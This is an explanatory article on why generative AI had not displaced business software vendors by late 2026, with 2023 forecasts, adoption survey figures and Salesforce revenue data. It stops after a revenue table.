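# Why generative AI did not quickly displace business software companies

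## What was predicted in 2023, and how business software is sold

Generative AI produces text, computer code, images or other content from instructions. Business software is what companies use to run their sales, accounts, payroll, customer service and office work. In November 2022 the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that runs on a large language model, a type of generative AI model that learns from very large amounts of text. Within months many investors and consultants were predicting that generative AI would disrupt the business software industry and perhaps allow other companies to take over much of it. As of late 2026, most larger businesses use AI in some form, but most still run the software they had before. The reasons have a lot to do with how companies choose, pay for and keep software.

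### How companies buy and keep software

Before the 2000s, companies mostly bought a licence for a program, installed it on their own machines ("on-premise") and paid again for the next version. Much business software is now sold as software as a service (SaaS). The vendor runs the program, and customers use it over the internet, usually paying a subscription for as long as they use it. Salesforce, a large SaaS vendor, sells software that sales staff use to keep track of customers. Workday's software handles staff records and finance, and ServiceNow's handles requests to a company's IT department. McLaughlin and Holmes, in *Businesses Still Dream of Using AI to Replace Enterprise Apps*, name these three as the usual examples of software under threat from AI. All three are established vendors, meaning they already had their customers when generative AI arrived.

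Some of these products are systems of record, which hold a company's authoritative data on customers, staff or money. Battery Ventures, a venture capital firm, lists the main kinds: customer-relationship management (CRM) for sales, enterprise-resource planning (ERP) for finance and supplies, and human-capital management (HCM) for staff. If a salesperson's spreadsheet and the CRM show different prices for a contract, the company uses the price in the CRM. Other programs read from the system of record and write to it. A tool for drafting emails doesn't have this role, and one employee can start or stop using it. In *The SaaSpocalypse May Be Overstated, But It’s Not Wrong*, Selland therefore treats personal productivity software as a separate case, with low switching costs. A switching cost is everything a customer must spend or risk to change products, apart from the new product's price.

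A large company's decision involves many more people. A department sets out what it needs and compares products. IT and security staff check that a product works with the existing systems and protects the data, and the purchasing and legal departments settle price and terms. Moving old data across, connecting the new product to the others and training the staff then takes longer. The contract usually runs for a fixed term, often a year or several years. At renewal the customer can carry on, cut the number of accounts or leave. Ed Sim, who invests in start-ups at boldstart ventures, argues in CXOTalk's *AI Agents and Systems of Record* that nobody tears out Salesforce, but that every renewal is a chance to merge systems or to hand work to AI agents (generative AI systems that carry out a task in several steps, using other software). Because of these fixed terms, a company that signed a three-year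 contract in early 2023 could decide that spring to replace the product and still be paying for it at the start of 2026.

Customers usually pay for business software by the seat, meaning for each employee who has an account. According to Activant Capital's *Software is dead* (2026), buyers accepted this because the value they got from a program rose with the number of people using it. A company that pays $100 a month for each of 1,000 support staff spends $1.2 million a year. If AI lets 700 people do the same work, the bill falls to $840,000, even though the company still uses the same software. The main alternative is usage pricing, where the vendor charges for the work the software does, for example per conversation or per token (the small unit of text that AI models read and write).

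The claim that AI is replacing business software can refer to adoption, intensity or displacement. Adoption is whether a business uses generative AI at all. Intensity is how much an adopting business uses it, measured in spending, tokens, departments or tasks. Displacement is when a customer drops an existing software product, or pays less for it, because of AI. An insurer that buys fifty ChatGPT accounts for its marketing team has adopted generative AI. If 5,000 claims handlers later use it all day, intensity is high, but the insurer may still pay as much for its other software as before, or more if vendors charge extra for AI features. Displacement begins when the insurer cancels its help-desk product, or renews it with 300 fewer seats, because AI now answers the letters.

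### The forecasts

On 11 October 2023, Gartner (2023), a research firm that advises companies on technology, forecast that by 2026 more than 80 percent of enterprises "will have used" generative AI models or application programming interfaces (APIs, which let one program call another), "and/or deployed" applications with generative AI in their real operations, up from under 5 percent in 2023. The forecast was about adoption, so it could come true without any vendor losing a customer. It was also loose, since a company with one team calling one model would seem to qualify. Gartner based it on rising demand in health care, law, finance, government and other fields. Its analyst Arun Chandrasekaran cautioned that inaccurate and invented answers might limit how far the applications spread.

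Investors made bolder claims, and made them earlier. In a set of ideas for 2023 from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), the partner Sarah Wang predicted that "AI is eating software" and that its effects on productivity in large companies would start to show that year. In January Garg (2023), a partner at the venture firm Foundation Capital, wrote that AI would remake every major category of enterprise software, sooner and more radically than people expected, and that in most cases established vendors would be unable to respond effectively. But Garg acknowledged in the same newsletter that most companies that used AI at all used it for dull tasks and struggled to get value from it, and that running a large language model in daily business seemed to them a "futuristic fantasy". In February Wayne Hu of the venture firm SignalFire said in the *Taipei Times* (2023) that investors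 were suddenly all talking about how ChatGPT might eliminate millions of office jobs and disrupt trillion-dollar industries.

In March 2023, Saam Motamedi, a partner at the venture firm Greylock, told a Morgan Stanley conference that the familiar categories of business software were going through very material disruption for the first time in a long while. He added that "a lot of these markets are for grabs", according to the transcript in Greylock's *AI’s Transformative Power*. The full idiom appears in his undated Greylock profile, *Saam Motamedi*: "market leadership will be up for grabs". The expression is common, and he may not have been the first to apply it to software. His main reason was how fast the models were improving, which kept surprising even people who had invested in them for years. He also expected vendors that already had users and proprietary data to build the models into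 their products, and said they might do very well from it.

Predictions with deadlines were rarer, but that spring his colleague Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, said that every profession would have a "copilot", an AI assistant somewhere between useful and essential, within two to five years. In February, Eric Sheridan, who covers internet companies at Goldman Sachs, had given a shorter timeframe for consumer products only. In the bank's *Are we on the cusp of a generative AI revolution?* (2023), he expected these products to incorporate more AI over the next six to twelve months than over the previous five years.

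In April 2023, Foundation Capital's *Software ate the world. Now AI is coming for software* declared that software "stands on the brink of being devoured itself". The title plays on the investor Marc Andreessen's 2011 slogan that software was eating the world. Foundation Capital reasoned that traditional software follows fixed rules, while software with AI inside can improve itself because it learns from new inputs and can write new code and data. The firm set no date. It also expected the market for software to grow tenfold. If a company spends $1,000 on productivity software for each office worker, and AI doubles what that worker gets done, the company should be willing to pay much more than $1,000. On this view, the old kind of product was in danger, and possibly the companies that made it, even as total spending on software rose.

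The investment firm Tidemark opened its *AI & Vertical SaaS (Circa 2023)* by reporting that "most people" expected AI to be an extinction-level event for software companies, a view it called "only sort-of true". After two meetings with more than 25 late-stage software companies, and many other conversations, its partners thought that software companies could survive through a difficult evolution, in which many would fail and some would come out more profitable than ever. They also wrote that some of their own thesis was almost certainly wrong.

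Consultants' predictions were less dire and more specific. Bain's *How AI Is Recoding the Software Business Model* (2023) reported that 89 percent of the software companies it surveyed were already building AI into their products, but it also described several ways they could lose business. Customers might use AI to write their own software instead of buying it. A sharp fall in the number of users would hurt vendors that charge by the seat. Vendors that serve one industry might lose their edge, because general-purpose rivals could use language models to acquire the industry's specialist knowledge cheaply. Some categories, including customer experience management and tools for building applications with little or no code, might face an "existential threat". Bain did not say when any of this might happen.

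In *The Software Investor's Handbook to Generative AI*, published on 9 November 2023, stock analysts at the Canadian bank RBC wrote that investors were overestimating the short-term impact of generative AI and underestimating its long-term impact. They put large established vendors with data and distribution first on their list of likely winners, provided those vendors moved quickly. They thought the danger was greatest for old on-premise vendors, companies that did not rebuild their products around AI, analytics companies passing themselves off as AI companies, and companies whose basic function a model might take over. The analysts called this last group perhaps the most important and the most controversial, because judging it meant thinking years ahead. They had simple task-management tools in mind, and listed Asana and Smartsheet, which sell such tools, as at risk. They generally expected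 almost no direct revenue from generative AI in 2024 outside Microsoft. They also expected it to cost about five times as much to run as ordinary cloud computing, and thought it could reduce software companies' gross margins (the share of revenue left after the cost of delivering the service) from 75 to 60 percent, while revenue might double.

The forecast with the most numbers was McKinsey's *Navigating the generative AI disruption in software* (2024), which predicted that the effect on the software industry would be "greater and faster" than that of the move to SaaS. Large companies spent about $15 billion on generative AI in 2023, or about 2 percent of the enterprise software market, a share that SaaS had taken four years to reach. McKinsey expected spending of $175 billion to $250 billion by 2027. Based on a survey of software executives and IT buyers, it also predicted that vendor switching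 would rise by five to ten percentage points, and might double. It expected building software in-house to stay "relatively muted" for three to four years, though even that meant a shift of $35 billion to $40 billion. In a separate exhibit, McKinsey extended the disruption to the "overwhelming majority" of the software market. The spending comparison is decent evidence of fast adoption, but McKinsey based its prediction that customers would also leave their old vendors mainly on what executives expected and its own experience with clients.

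| Forecaster | Date | What the forecast concerned | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garg | January 2023 | Displacement in every major category | None |
| Hoffman, at Greylock | March 2023 | Adoption: a copilot for every profession | Two to five years |
| Foundation Capital | April 2023 | Displacement of older products in a much larger market | None |
| Bain | 2023 | Displacement through in-house building and fewer seats | None |
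| Gartner | October 2023 | Adoption by over 80 percent of enterprises | 2026 |
| RBC | November 2023 | Displacement of certain kinds of vendor | None, but "years out" |
| McKinsey | 2024 | Intensity: $175 billion to $250 billion of spending | 2027 |
| McKinsey | 2024 | Displacement: five to ten points more vendor switching | None for the full rise |

The forecasts that gave dates were mostly about adoption and spending. Hardly anyone who predicted displacement gave a year, which makes it hard to tell a mistaken forecast from an early one. Many of the forecasters also had something to gain. Venture firms own shares in the start-ups that would profit, and consultancies sell advice on the disruption they describe. In Foundation Capital's *Incumbents vs. Startups*, published in November 2023, Ashu Garg acknowledged that he was a long-time champion of start-ups and naturally inclined to their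 side.

### The reasoning behind them

The displacement forecasts share an argument, though few forecasters state all of it. Code becomes cheap to write, so products become easy to copy. Plain language replaces menus, so users no longer depend on the screens they know. Companies need fewer seats because fewer workers can do the same work. As a result, customers leave, or stay and pay less.

By 2023 there was already some evidence that generative AI lowered the cost of writing software. McKinsey cited estimates that it raised developers' productivity by 35 to 45 percent. RBC's analysts repeated figures from GitHub, which sells the tool in question, that AI was writing 46 percent of new code and making developers 55 percent faster. Another part of Bain's *Technology Report* said that lower development costs would reduce barriers to entry and let start-ups with few resources deliver products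 sooner. Chris Paik took this argument furthest in a 2024 essay, *The End of Software*. According to the summary in *AI agents need systems of work, not record* (Man, 2025), he argued that software had never been easier to build and that an explosion of new tools would follow. But established vendors can use the same AI coding tools, and McKinsey noted that they could add features faster and widen their margins. Lower development costs help a newcomer catch up only if writing the program was the main barrier to entry.

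Someone who has spent years learning a CRM's menus has a reason to resist switching to a new one. If the same person can type "show me the contracts that expire in March", that knowledge matters less, and McKinsey expected people to get used to new software faster as a result. RBC's analysts compared the change to the move from typed commands to windows and icons, and expected some software to become "chat-first". Bain asked whether the chat box would belong to the existing product, to a new portal for all of a company's processes, or to a general messaging tool such as Slack or Teams. In the latter two cases, the older vendor might keep the data but lose daily contact with the user. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, later took this idea further, claiming, in Battery Ventures' paraphrase, that traditional SaaS applications would be left as "dumb databases".

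The seat argument is the most mechanical of the four, and it doesn't depend on a rival product. Bain listed service desks, engineering, marketing and project management as areas where fewer users would hurt vendors. McKinsey estimated that automation could affect 15 to 30 percent of knowledge work in each department that adopted the new tools. But automating some tasks does not necessarily eliminate jobs, and the vendor's revenue falls only if the customer closes accounts. Hoffman, who was enthusiastic about generative AI in 2023, doubted that most companies would. He thought they would hire as many engineers, salespeople and marketers as they could, and that customer service would be the harder case. A vendor can also change what it charges for, as Bain advised.

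Much then depends on whether customers can leave. McKinsey predicted that generative AI would make leaving cheaper by lowering the cost of moving data, connecting systems and training users. The history of the industry gave this some support. When SaaS arrived, Salesforce took customers from the older vendor Siebel, and Workday took them from PeopleSoft. In August 2023, a16z's *When a platform shift reshapes the technology landscape, who wins?* generalised from such cases that "new winners emerge with new eras". Yet a16z's *The Greenfield Strategy*, which explains why start-ups should sell to newly formed companies, describes replacing installed software as "risky and expensive". If that is right, and stays right, large customers could keep renewing with their current vendors even if cheap copies and simple interfaces were plentiful. Vendors would still lose seats, since closing a user's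 account requires no migration.

### Those who expected slower change

John-David Lovelock, another analyst at Gartner, gave the plainest dissent on 19 July 2023. In Gartner's forecast of IT spending, he argued that the "best channel to market" for generative AI was the software, hardware and services that organisations already used. Vendors add new features every year as add-ons or upgrades. He expected most enterprises to adopt generative AI the same way, "in a slow and controlled manner", through tools already in their budgets. The spending figures were consistent with this view. Gartner expected companies to spend 13.7 percent more on software in 2023 and 14.1 percent more in 2024. It expected them to move money towards core applications such as ERP and CRM, and vendors' price rises to add to the total in 2023. It did not yet see a significant effect of generative AI on budgets. Lovelock's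 view is also compatible with the 80 percent forecast that Gartner published three months later, because a company whose vendor switches on an AI feature in an ordinary upgrade has deployed generative AI without replacing any software.

Half a year before that, Bornstein, Appenzeller and Casado (2023), in *Who Owns the Generative AI Platform?*, had applied the argument about copying to the start-ups. The three a16z investors had met dozens of founders and operators. They found AI applications growing very fast, with image generation, copywriting and code writing each past $100 million in annualised revenue. But many of these applications struggled to keep customers and differentiate themselves, since they ran on similar models, and their gross margins were often only 50 to 60 percent. The investors found little lasting protection against competitors anywhere in the new industry "outside of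 traditional moats for incumbents". Their examples of these moats, or barriers to competition, included an existing sales team and customers, and software that everyone already uses. They also wrote that such moats seldom last and that generative AI would have a massive impact on the software industry, so they were not predicting that established vendors were safe.

A Menlo Ventures survey of more than 450 executives in the United States and Europe that autumn pointed the same way. *The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (2023) reported that corporate spending on generative AI was "surprisingly small" compared with other kinds of software, and that established vendors dominated the market. Menlo invests in start-ups, so it had no obvious reason to want that result, although it also named three areas where it thought start-ups could win.

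The investor Sam Lessin was blunter, and Garg's November newsletter quotes him dismissing generative AI as a story that came out of "desperation" among venture capitalists. He expected the largest technology companies to add AI to their products and strengthen their position, small businesses to benefit as users, and start-ups to gain little. Garg supplied the best example for this view, an estimate by analysts that Microsoft could earn $14 billion a year from Copilot, the AI assistant it was adding to its office software, if only a tenth of its corporate customers took it up. People who agreed with Lessin were thinking of the arrival of the smartphone, when Salesforce and others turned their products into mobile apps and kept their customers, while those who disagreed were thinking of Uber and Airbnb, which used the phone to build services that had not existed before.

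Garg sided with the second camp but made a distinction that both camps could accept. Garg predicted that established vendors would win where AI is only an additional feature, and that start-ups would find openings where it changes how people work.

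## How many businesses use generative AI, and how much

Gartner forecast that more than 80 percent of enterprises would have used generative AI by 2026. The forecast is hard to check because published figures for 2026 range from about a quarter of businesses to nearly nine in ten. The figures differ because researchers ask different kinds of companies different questions. Many of the best-known figures also cover AI in general, including older techniques such as voice recognition, so they overstate how many businesses use generative AI.

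### Counting firms

The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey gets the most answers. Its sample is about 1.2 million businesses with employees, in every industry except farming. The Bureau surveys a sixth of them every two weeks, so each firm is asked once every twelve weeks for a year. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) uses answers to a longer set of AI questions that the Bureau added between November 2025 and February 2026. It reports a response rate of about 10 percent, or 117,000 businesses. The low response rate could distort the results if firms that use AI are either more or less willing than others to reply.

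When the Census Bureau first asked firms about AI, in September 2023, 3.7 percent had used it in the previous two weeks, according to the economist Alex Tabarrok in *AI and Employment* (2026). Two years later the figure was 10 percent. But the question covered only AI used "in producing goods or services", and the Bureau did not intend it to count simple tasks such as drafting emails, as it explained in *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). A firm could use AI to write advertisements, organise tax records or think up new products (examples from the research group EIG) and still truthfully answer no.

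In November 2025 the Bureau began asking instead about AI "in any of its business functions". The figure rose about seven points in two months, to 17.3 percent, and most of the rise must have come from the new wording. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a note for the Federal Reserve, compared five large industries before and after the change. The rate rose by 47 percent in professional services and by 159 percent in manufacturing, presumably because manufacturers were using AI more in their offices than on their production lines.

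Answers to the old and new questions cannot be combined into one trend. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo Global Management published a chart based on the old question that appeared to show large companies' use of AI falling. The programmer Simon Willison redrew the chart a year later in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026). Under the new question, use among firms with at least 250 employees rose from about 30 percent in February 2026 to 40.7 percent in early October. Differences in wording also seem to explain why Europe is ahead of the United States in surveys of firms but behind in surveys of workers. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026), the main European survey had long asked about uses such as marketing.

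The Bureau kept the question the same from November 2025 to early October 2026, and the share of all firms using AI rose from 17.3 to 24.6 percent, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. The Bureau then changed the wording again because a presidential order had renamed AI "Super Intelligence". The new question gives the old name in brackets and adds examples, such as generative tools for marketing. The next two results were 24.2 and 25.0 percent, the latter for the two weeks to 1 November. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) reported that 13.9 percent of firms did not know whether they used AI, up from 10 or 11 percent in late 2025, though nobody has established that the new name caused the increase. Excluding those firms would raise a figure of 25 percent to about 29 percent.

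The share of firms that use AI is smaller than the share of workers those firms employ, because most firms are tiny and large firms are more likely to use AI. For November 2025 to January 2026, Bonney and colleagues found that 18 percent of firms used AI, or 32 percent when they weighted each firm by its number of employees. Suppose, for example, that there are 90 firms with 5 workers each, of which 16 percent use AI, and 10 firms with 500 workers each, of which 34 percent do. On average, 17.8 percent of the 100 firms would use AI, and those firms would employ 32.5 percent of all workers. The weighted figure is close to the large firms' adoption rate because they employ 92 percent of the workers.

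According to Allen, U.S. firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95 percent of all firms and employ 26.6 percent of workers, while firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9 percent and employ 56.2 percent. For a software vendor whose revenue comes mostly from large customers, an AI adoption rate weighted by employment is therefore more relevant than the share of firms using AI. But the weighted rate counts everyone whose employer uses AI somewhere, and many of them may never use it.

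In the same Census survey, AI use reached 50 to 60 percent among very large firms in information, finance and professional services. Across all industries, only about 40 percent of firms with at least 250 employees used AI in autumn 2026. The common claim that most larger businesses use AI therefore rests on other evidence.

### Asking executives and workers, and reading invoices

Executives report much more AI use than the Census Bureau finds. In November 2025 the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta asked senior leaders of US firms about AI. Allen reported that, weighted by employment, 78 percent of firms had adopted AI and 54 percent used large language models. The second figure is closer to what the forecasters of 2023 had in mind. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that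 69 percent of their firms used AI. The highest figure came from McKinsey's 2026 survey, in which nearly nine in ten respondents reported regular use in at least one business function. But Benaich (2026) pointed out in *AI adoption in 2026* that 36 percent of McKinsey's 1,719 respondents worked at organisations with revenue above $1 billion.

Allen attributes much of the gap between the Census and Atlanta surveys to firm size. Nearly all of the Census Bureau's respondents are small firms, as most American firms are, while more than a quarter of Atlanta's have 250 or more employees. But the weighted Census figure from roughly the same months is 32 percent, still 46 points below Atlanta's 78 percent, so weighting closes only about a quarter of the original 60-point gap.

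Allen offers several other explanations. The Census Bureau designed its first question to capture substantial use, and firms that have answered it before may still read it that way. Executives may know more about what their company does than whoever fills in the Census form. They may also feel pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency, which would raise their figures. Nobody has measured how much each factor contributes. It seems safest to treat the Census figures as a low estimate of use and the executives' as a high one. Allen likewise calls the Atlanta figure a good upper bound on workers' access to AI tools.

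Surveys of workers fall in between. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming ask a national sample of Americans aged 18 to 64 whether they use generative AI for their job. The share who did was 40.7 percent in November 2025 and 45.2 percent in May 2026, according to Nordqvist (2026), in *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI*. In August it was down to 40.5 percent, according to Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, which publishes their results. One lower reading doesn't establish a decline, and worker surveys had already diverged earlier in the year, with one showing a fall and others a rise towards 50 percent, as the Stanford Digital Economy Lab noted in *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*

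A worker survey should give a lower figure than an employment-weighted survey of firms. If 300 people at a company of 1,000 use AI, the worker survey counts 300 and the firm survey counts all 1,000. But a worker survey can also pick up use that the firm does not report. Bonney and colleagues found that workers used AI for their tasks in 23 percent of firms, while 18 percent of firms used it in a business function. Some of those workers were at firms that had not formally adopted AI.

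Payment records, unlike surveys, don't depend on anyone's memory or on the wording of a question. Ramp, a US company that provides corporate cards and bill-payment software, examines receipts and invoices from more than 85,000 US businesses. It counts a business as an adopter in any month it pays for an AI product. In October 2026, 56.8 percent of its customers were adopters, according to *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026) by its lead economist, Ara Kharazian. The September figure was 55.9 percent, about 12 points higher than a year earlier.

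Ramp's customers include Stripe, Shopify and Visa, as well as dentists, churches and building firms. Software start-ups make up less than 10 percent of them. The customers are larger than the typical American firm. Kharazian also describes them, in Ramp's account of its data, as fast-growing and quick to take up new technology. He argues that they indicate where other businesses will end up. That may be right, but a company that has already moved its finances to a young technology firm is probably more open to AI than one that has not.

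Differences in size and industry explain little of the gap between Ramp's figures and the Census Bureau's. In September 2026, half of Ramp's customers with fewer than 25 employees paid for AI, while in the Census survey only 21 to 23 percent of firms in each size class below 20 employees had used it. In retail, the figures were 49.9 percent at Ramp in September and about 14 percent in the Census survey in May. Ramp's customers may be unusually keen on AI even for their size and industry, or many firms that use AI may not report it to the Census Bureau, or both. Ramp favours the second explanation.

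Payment data can also mislead. Ramp's index counts a company with one forgotten subscription as an adopter but misses a company whose staff all use free chatbots. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) adds that the index leaves out AI features built into other software. A company that uses only the AI in its existing CRM would therefore not count as an adopter. This omission matters here because Gartner's John-David Lovelock expected most companies to get generative AI through such features.

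| Source | Who is covered | What counts as use | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kent Applied, from Census data | US firms with employees | AI in any business function in the last two weeks | To 1 November 2026 | 25.0% of firms |
| Bonney and colleagues, from Census data | The same, weighted by employment | The same | November 2025 to January 2026 | 32% |
| Allen, from the Atlanta survey | US executives, weighted by employment | Firm uses AI; firm uses large language models | November 2025 | 78%; 54% |
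| Yotzov and colleagues | Executives in four countries | Firm uses AI | Published 2026 | 69% of firms |
| Harvard University | US workers aged 18 to 64 | Generative AI for their job | August 2026 | 40.5% of workers |
| Kharazian | Ramp's US customers | Any payment for an AI product that month | October 2026 | 56.8% of customers |
| Benaich, on McKinsey's survey | Respondents in 97 countries | Regular AI use in at least one function | May to June 2026 | Nearly nine in ten |

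### How much the adopters use it

All these measures count a company the same whether one person uses AI or everyone does. The Census Bureau's longer questionnaire therefore listed 15 business functions, such as finance, customer service and research, and asked which used AI. Bonney and colleagues found that 57 percent of adopters used it in three or fewer functions. The most common were sales and marketing (52 percent), strategy and business development (45 percent) and IT (41 percent). Few firms used it in production, distribution or purchasing. In 65 percent of firms, employees' own use was limited to three or fewer kinds of task, most often writing or editing.

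Few firms report that AI has changed how many people they employ, which bears on the argument that AI would reduce the number of software seats by reducing the number of workers. According to Tabarrok, when the Bureau asked firms whether AI had changed their total employment in the previous six months, 2.0 percent reported a decrease, 2.3 percent an increase and the rest no change, and the answers had been much the same two years earlier. But Bonney and colleagues also found that firms using AI in more functions, and investing more in changing their operations around it, were more likely to report job losses. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that vendors who charge by the seat have more to fear from firms using AI more intensively than from more firms using it.

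Hours of use measure intensity more directly. According to Harvard University's tracker, American workers spent an estimated 5.3 percent of their working hours using generative AI in August 2026, down from 6.3 percent in May. In a 40-hour week, that is a little over two hours per worker, or about five hours per worker who uses it. Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues reported less, an average of 1.5 hours a week. In November 2025, 40.7 percent of workers used generative AI for their jobs, but only 12 percent had used it daily in the previous week. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) describes adoption as "widespread but shallow". Workers use generative AI in many occupations and for many tasks, but in most of those occupations and tasks, fewer than half of workers use it.

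Spending is far more uneven than hours. Among firms on Ramp that pay for AI, the median firm spent $16.32 per employee in October 2026, according to Kharazian. The top 10 percent spent $801 and the top 1 percent $10,200, more than 600 times the median. At those rates, a 100-person firm would spend under $20,000 a year at the median and more than $12 million in the top 1 percent. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* (2026), published in June, gave the three figures as $11.38, $611 and $7,449. The median has since grown by about 43 percent, slightly faster than the top, but it started so low that the increase adds little to total spending.

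In Ramp's data, 1 percent of businesses supply 80 percent of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, earn from the whole group. Most of these heavy spenders are venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services, and engineering teams account for most of the spending that has been categorized. An AI company's fast-growing business revenue may therefore come from a small group of software and finance firms. A bank or retailer with a few hundred subscriptions adds almost nothing to that revenue, though it counts as much as any other business in adoption figures.

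Spending understates the growth in use because prices are falling. Ramp found that, among the customers whose tokens it tracks, weekly spending on tokens rose 8.9 percent between late September and late October 2026, while the number of tokens used rose 37.1 percent.

OpenAI's larger customers have quickly increased their use of its models. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) uses OpenAI's own records to study organisations that had bought ChatGPT Enterprise, the version of ChatGPT that a company administers centrally for its staff. Between June 2025 and March 2026, the total amount of text the models produced for these organisations, measured in output tokens, grew roughly sevenfold. Among organisations that had already adopted the product by June 2025, it grew about fourfold, so early adopters and newer customers each account for about half of the total growth.

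To see which companies buy the product, the researchers also matched customer accounts to financial data on American public companies. They compared 417 adopters with 11,784 companies that had no account. The median adopter had 2,934 employees and the median non-adopter 424. Larger companies were more likely to adopt, but larger adopters used the product less per employee. Non-adopters may use a rival's product.

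Three of the five researchers work for OpenAI, and the other two, from Columbia and Wharton, were its paid contractors. They report growth relative to June 2025 and not absolute numbers of tokens, so outsiders cannot tell how much use there was at the start. More tokens also do not always mean more work, since a model that writes longer answers produces more of them. Use sped up in early 2026 among all groups of customers at once, regardless of when they had joined, which looks more like the effect of better models or new features than of companies gradually learning what to do with the product. But the fourfold growth among existing customers is large enough that it seems very likely their use did deepen somewhat.

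Stevens and Kharazian (2026) concluded in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, written for Ramp, that employees still start and supervise most AI use during working hours. Much of the excitement about AI agents had assumed that they would work without people. Stevens and Kharazian looked at the days of the week on which businesses use tokens. If agents worked around the clock, their use would be spread evenly and Sunday's share would be a seventh, or 14.3 percent. Sunday's share was 9.8 percent in the last quarter of 2025 and fell to 6.3 percent by the third quarter of 2026, about the same as its 6.5 percent share of corporate card transactions.

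This is good evidence against round-the-clock "software factories", but weaker evidence against automation in general. An agent that answers customers' emails or checks invoices would also be busiest on weekdays, when those arrive. The falling share could also reflect new customers with ordinary office hours being added to start-ups whose engineers work at weekends. Either way, a company whose staff have to start the work still needs them, and probably most of their software accounts.

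### Slow compared with what?

Whether business use of generative AI has "lagged" depends on the comparison, but it has grown quickly compared with earlier technologies. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024) found that, measured from each technology's first mass-market product, generative AI had spread at work as fast as the PC, and that overall use, at work and at home, had grown faster than that of either the PC or the internet. In late 2024, 27 percent of employed Americans had used generative AI for work in the previous week. According to figures for overall use reported in the *Harvard Crimson* (Delcid, Gao and Jeon, 2024), about 39 percent of Americans aged 18 to 64 were using generative AI within two years of ChatGPT's launch, compared with about 20 percent for the internet after two years and for PCs after three.

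Generative AI use has since grown faster than PC use did at work too. According to Harvard University's tracker, about 44 percent of workers now use generative AI, and PCs took three times as long to reach a similar level.

The comparison favors generative AI in one respect, because it is cheaper to try than computers were. In the 1980s an employer usually had to buy a computer before anyone could use one at work. Today an employee can open a free chatbot on a machine and an internet connection that the company already pays for, and perhaps try it a few times a month. Quick adoption is therefore expected, and the number of users is a weaker sign of how committed their companies are. Even so, the figures make it unlikely that businesses have been unusually slow to pick up generative AI.

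The forecasts made in 2023 have a mixed record. Gartner's 80 percent is right by McKinsey's survey, which leans towards large organisations, but looks too high by the Atlanta survey, in which firms using large language models employed 54 percent of workers in late 2025. The Census figures are not comparable, because Gartner counted any company that had ever used a generative model, while the Census Bureau asks about use in the last two weeks. Reid Hoffman forecast a copilot for every profession by 2028. Workers in most occupations can already find an assistant of some kind, but fewer than half of them use one.

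The forecasts of displacement depended on much heavier use than this. To replace a company's help desk or sales software, or even to cut the number of seats by much, AI has to do a large part of the work that people now do in those programs. In August 2026 American workers still used generative AI for only about 5 percent of their working hours, and Ramp's weekend figures show little sign of agents doing much of the work unattended.

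## What happened to software companies' customers, sales and share prices

If generative AI had displaced much business software by now, the companies selling that software would be losing customers or earning less from each one. Public companies report revenue every quarter, so a large drop would be hard to hide. But a company's total revenue can grow even while many of its old customers leave.

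### How to tell whether customers are leaving

Investors also use two measures that exclude new customers. Attrition is the share of a vendor's subscription revenue that it loses in a year because customers cancel or cut back. Net revenue retention is what the vendor's customers from a year ago pay now, divided by what they paid then, so it reflects both those losses and any extra spending by the customers who stayed.

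Suppose a vendor has 100 customers who each pay $10,000 a year, or $1 million in total. Eight of them leave during the year, so attrition is 8 percent and the vendor loses $80,000. Some of the remaining customers buy more or accept higher prices, which adds $150,000. The original 100 customers now bring in $1,070,000, so net revenue retention is 107 percent. New customers bring in another $50,000. The vendor's revenue therefore grows 12 percent, even if AI caused all of the $80,000 in losses.

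Attrition would therefore show displacement sooner than revenue would, but fixed contract terms delay it too. If contracts last three years and end at evenly spread dates, only a third of the revenue comes up for renewal each year. Annual attrition of 8 percent would then mean that the vendor lost about 24 percent of the revenue up for renewal. If many customers decided in the same month to leave, their departures would take three years to show up in full.

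### Salesforce's accounts since 2023

Salesforce is a good test case because it is a common example of a company under threat from AI, sells mostly by the seat, and regularly reports its attrition. Its revenue grew 18 percent in the year to January 2023, 11 percent the next year and 9 percent the year after. The sharpest slowdown came during 2023, when the Census Bureau found that only 3.7 percent of American firms used AI, so higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic boom in software buying are likelier causes than AI.

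Salesforce's growth then held fairly steady. Revenue rose 10 percent in the quarter from May to July 2025, according to the company's *Exceeds Guidance Across All Metrics* (2025), and 8.6 percent in the next quarter, according to SiliconANGLE's *Salesforce’s AI bets gain momentum, but overall growth remains sluggish* (2025). Verdict's *Salesforce Q4 net income climbs* (2026) reported 12 percent growth for the quarter to January 2026, but that figure included sales from Informatica, a data-management company Salesforce had since bought.

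Informatica has added about four and a half percentage points to Salesforce's growth in each quarter since. It contributed $456 million in May to July 2026 (Salesforce, 2026) and $470 million in August to October (Xinhua, *Salesforce reports record Q3 revenue despite falling net income*, 2026). Salesforce's total revenue for August to October was $11.63 billion. Excluding Informatica, it was $11.16 billion, about 9 percent more than the $10.26 billion of a year earlier.

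| Quarter | Salesforce's revenue | Growth on a year earlier | Growth without Informatica |
|---|---|---|---|
| May to July 2025 | $10.2 billion | 10% | 10% |
| August to October 2025 | $10.26 billion | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| November 2025 to January 2026 | $11.2 billion | 12% | Below 12% |
| February to April 2026 | $11.13 billion | 13% | About 9% |
| May to July 2026 | $11.35 billion | 11% | 6 to 7% |
| August to October 2026 | $11.63 billion | 13% | About 9% |

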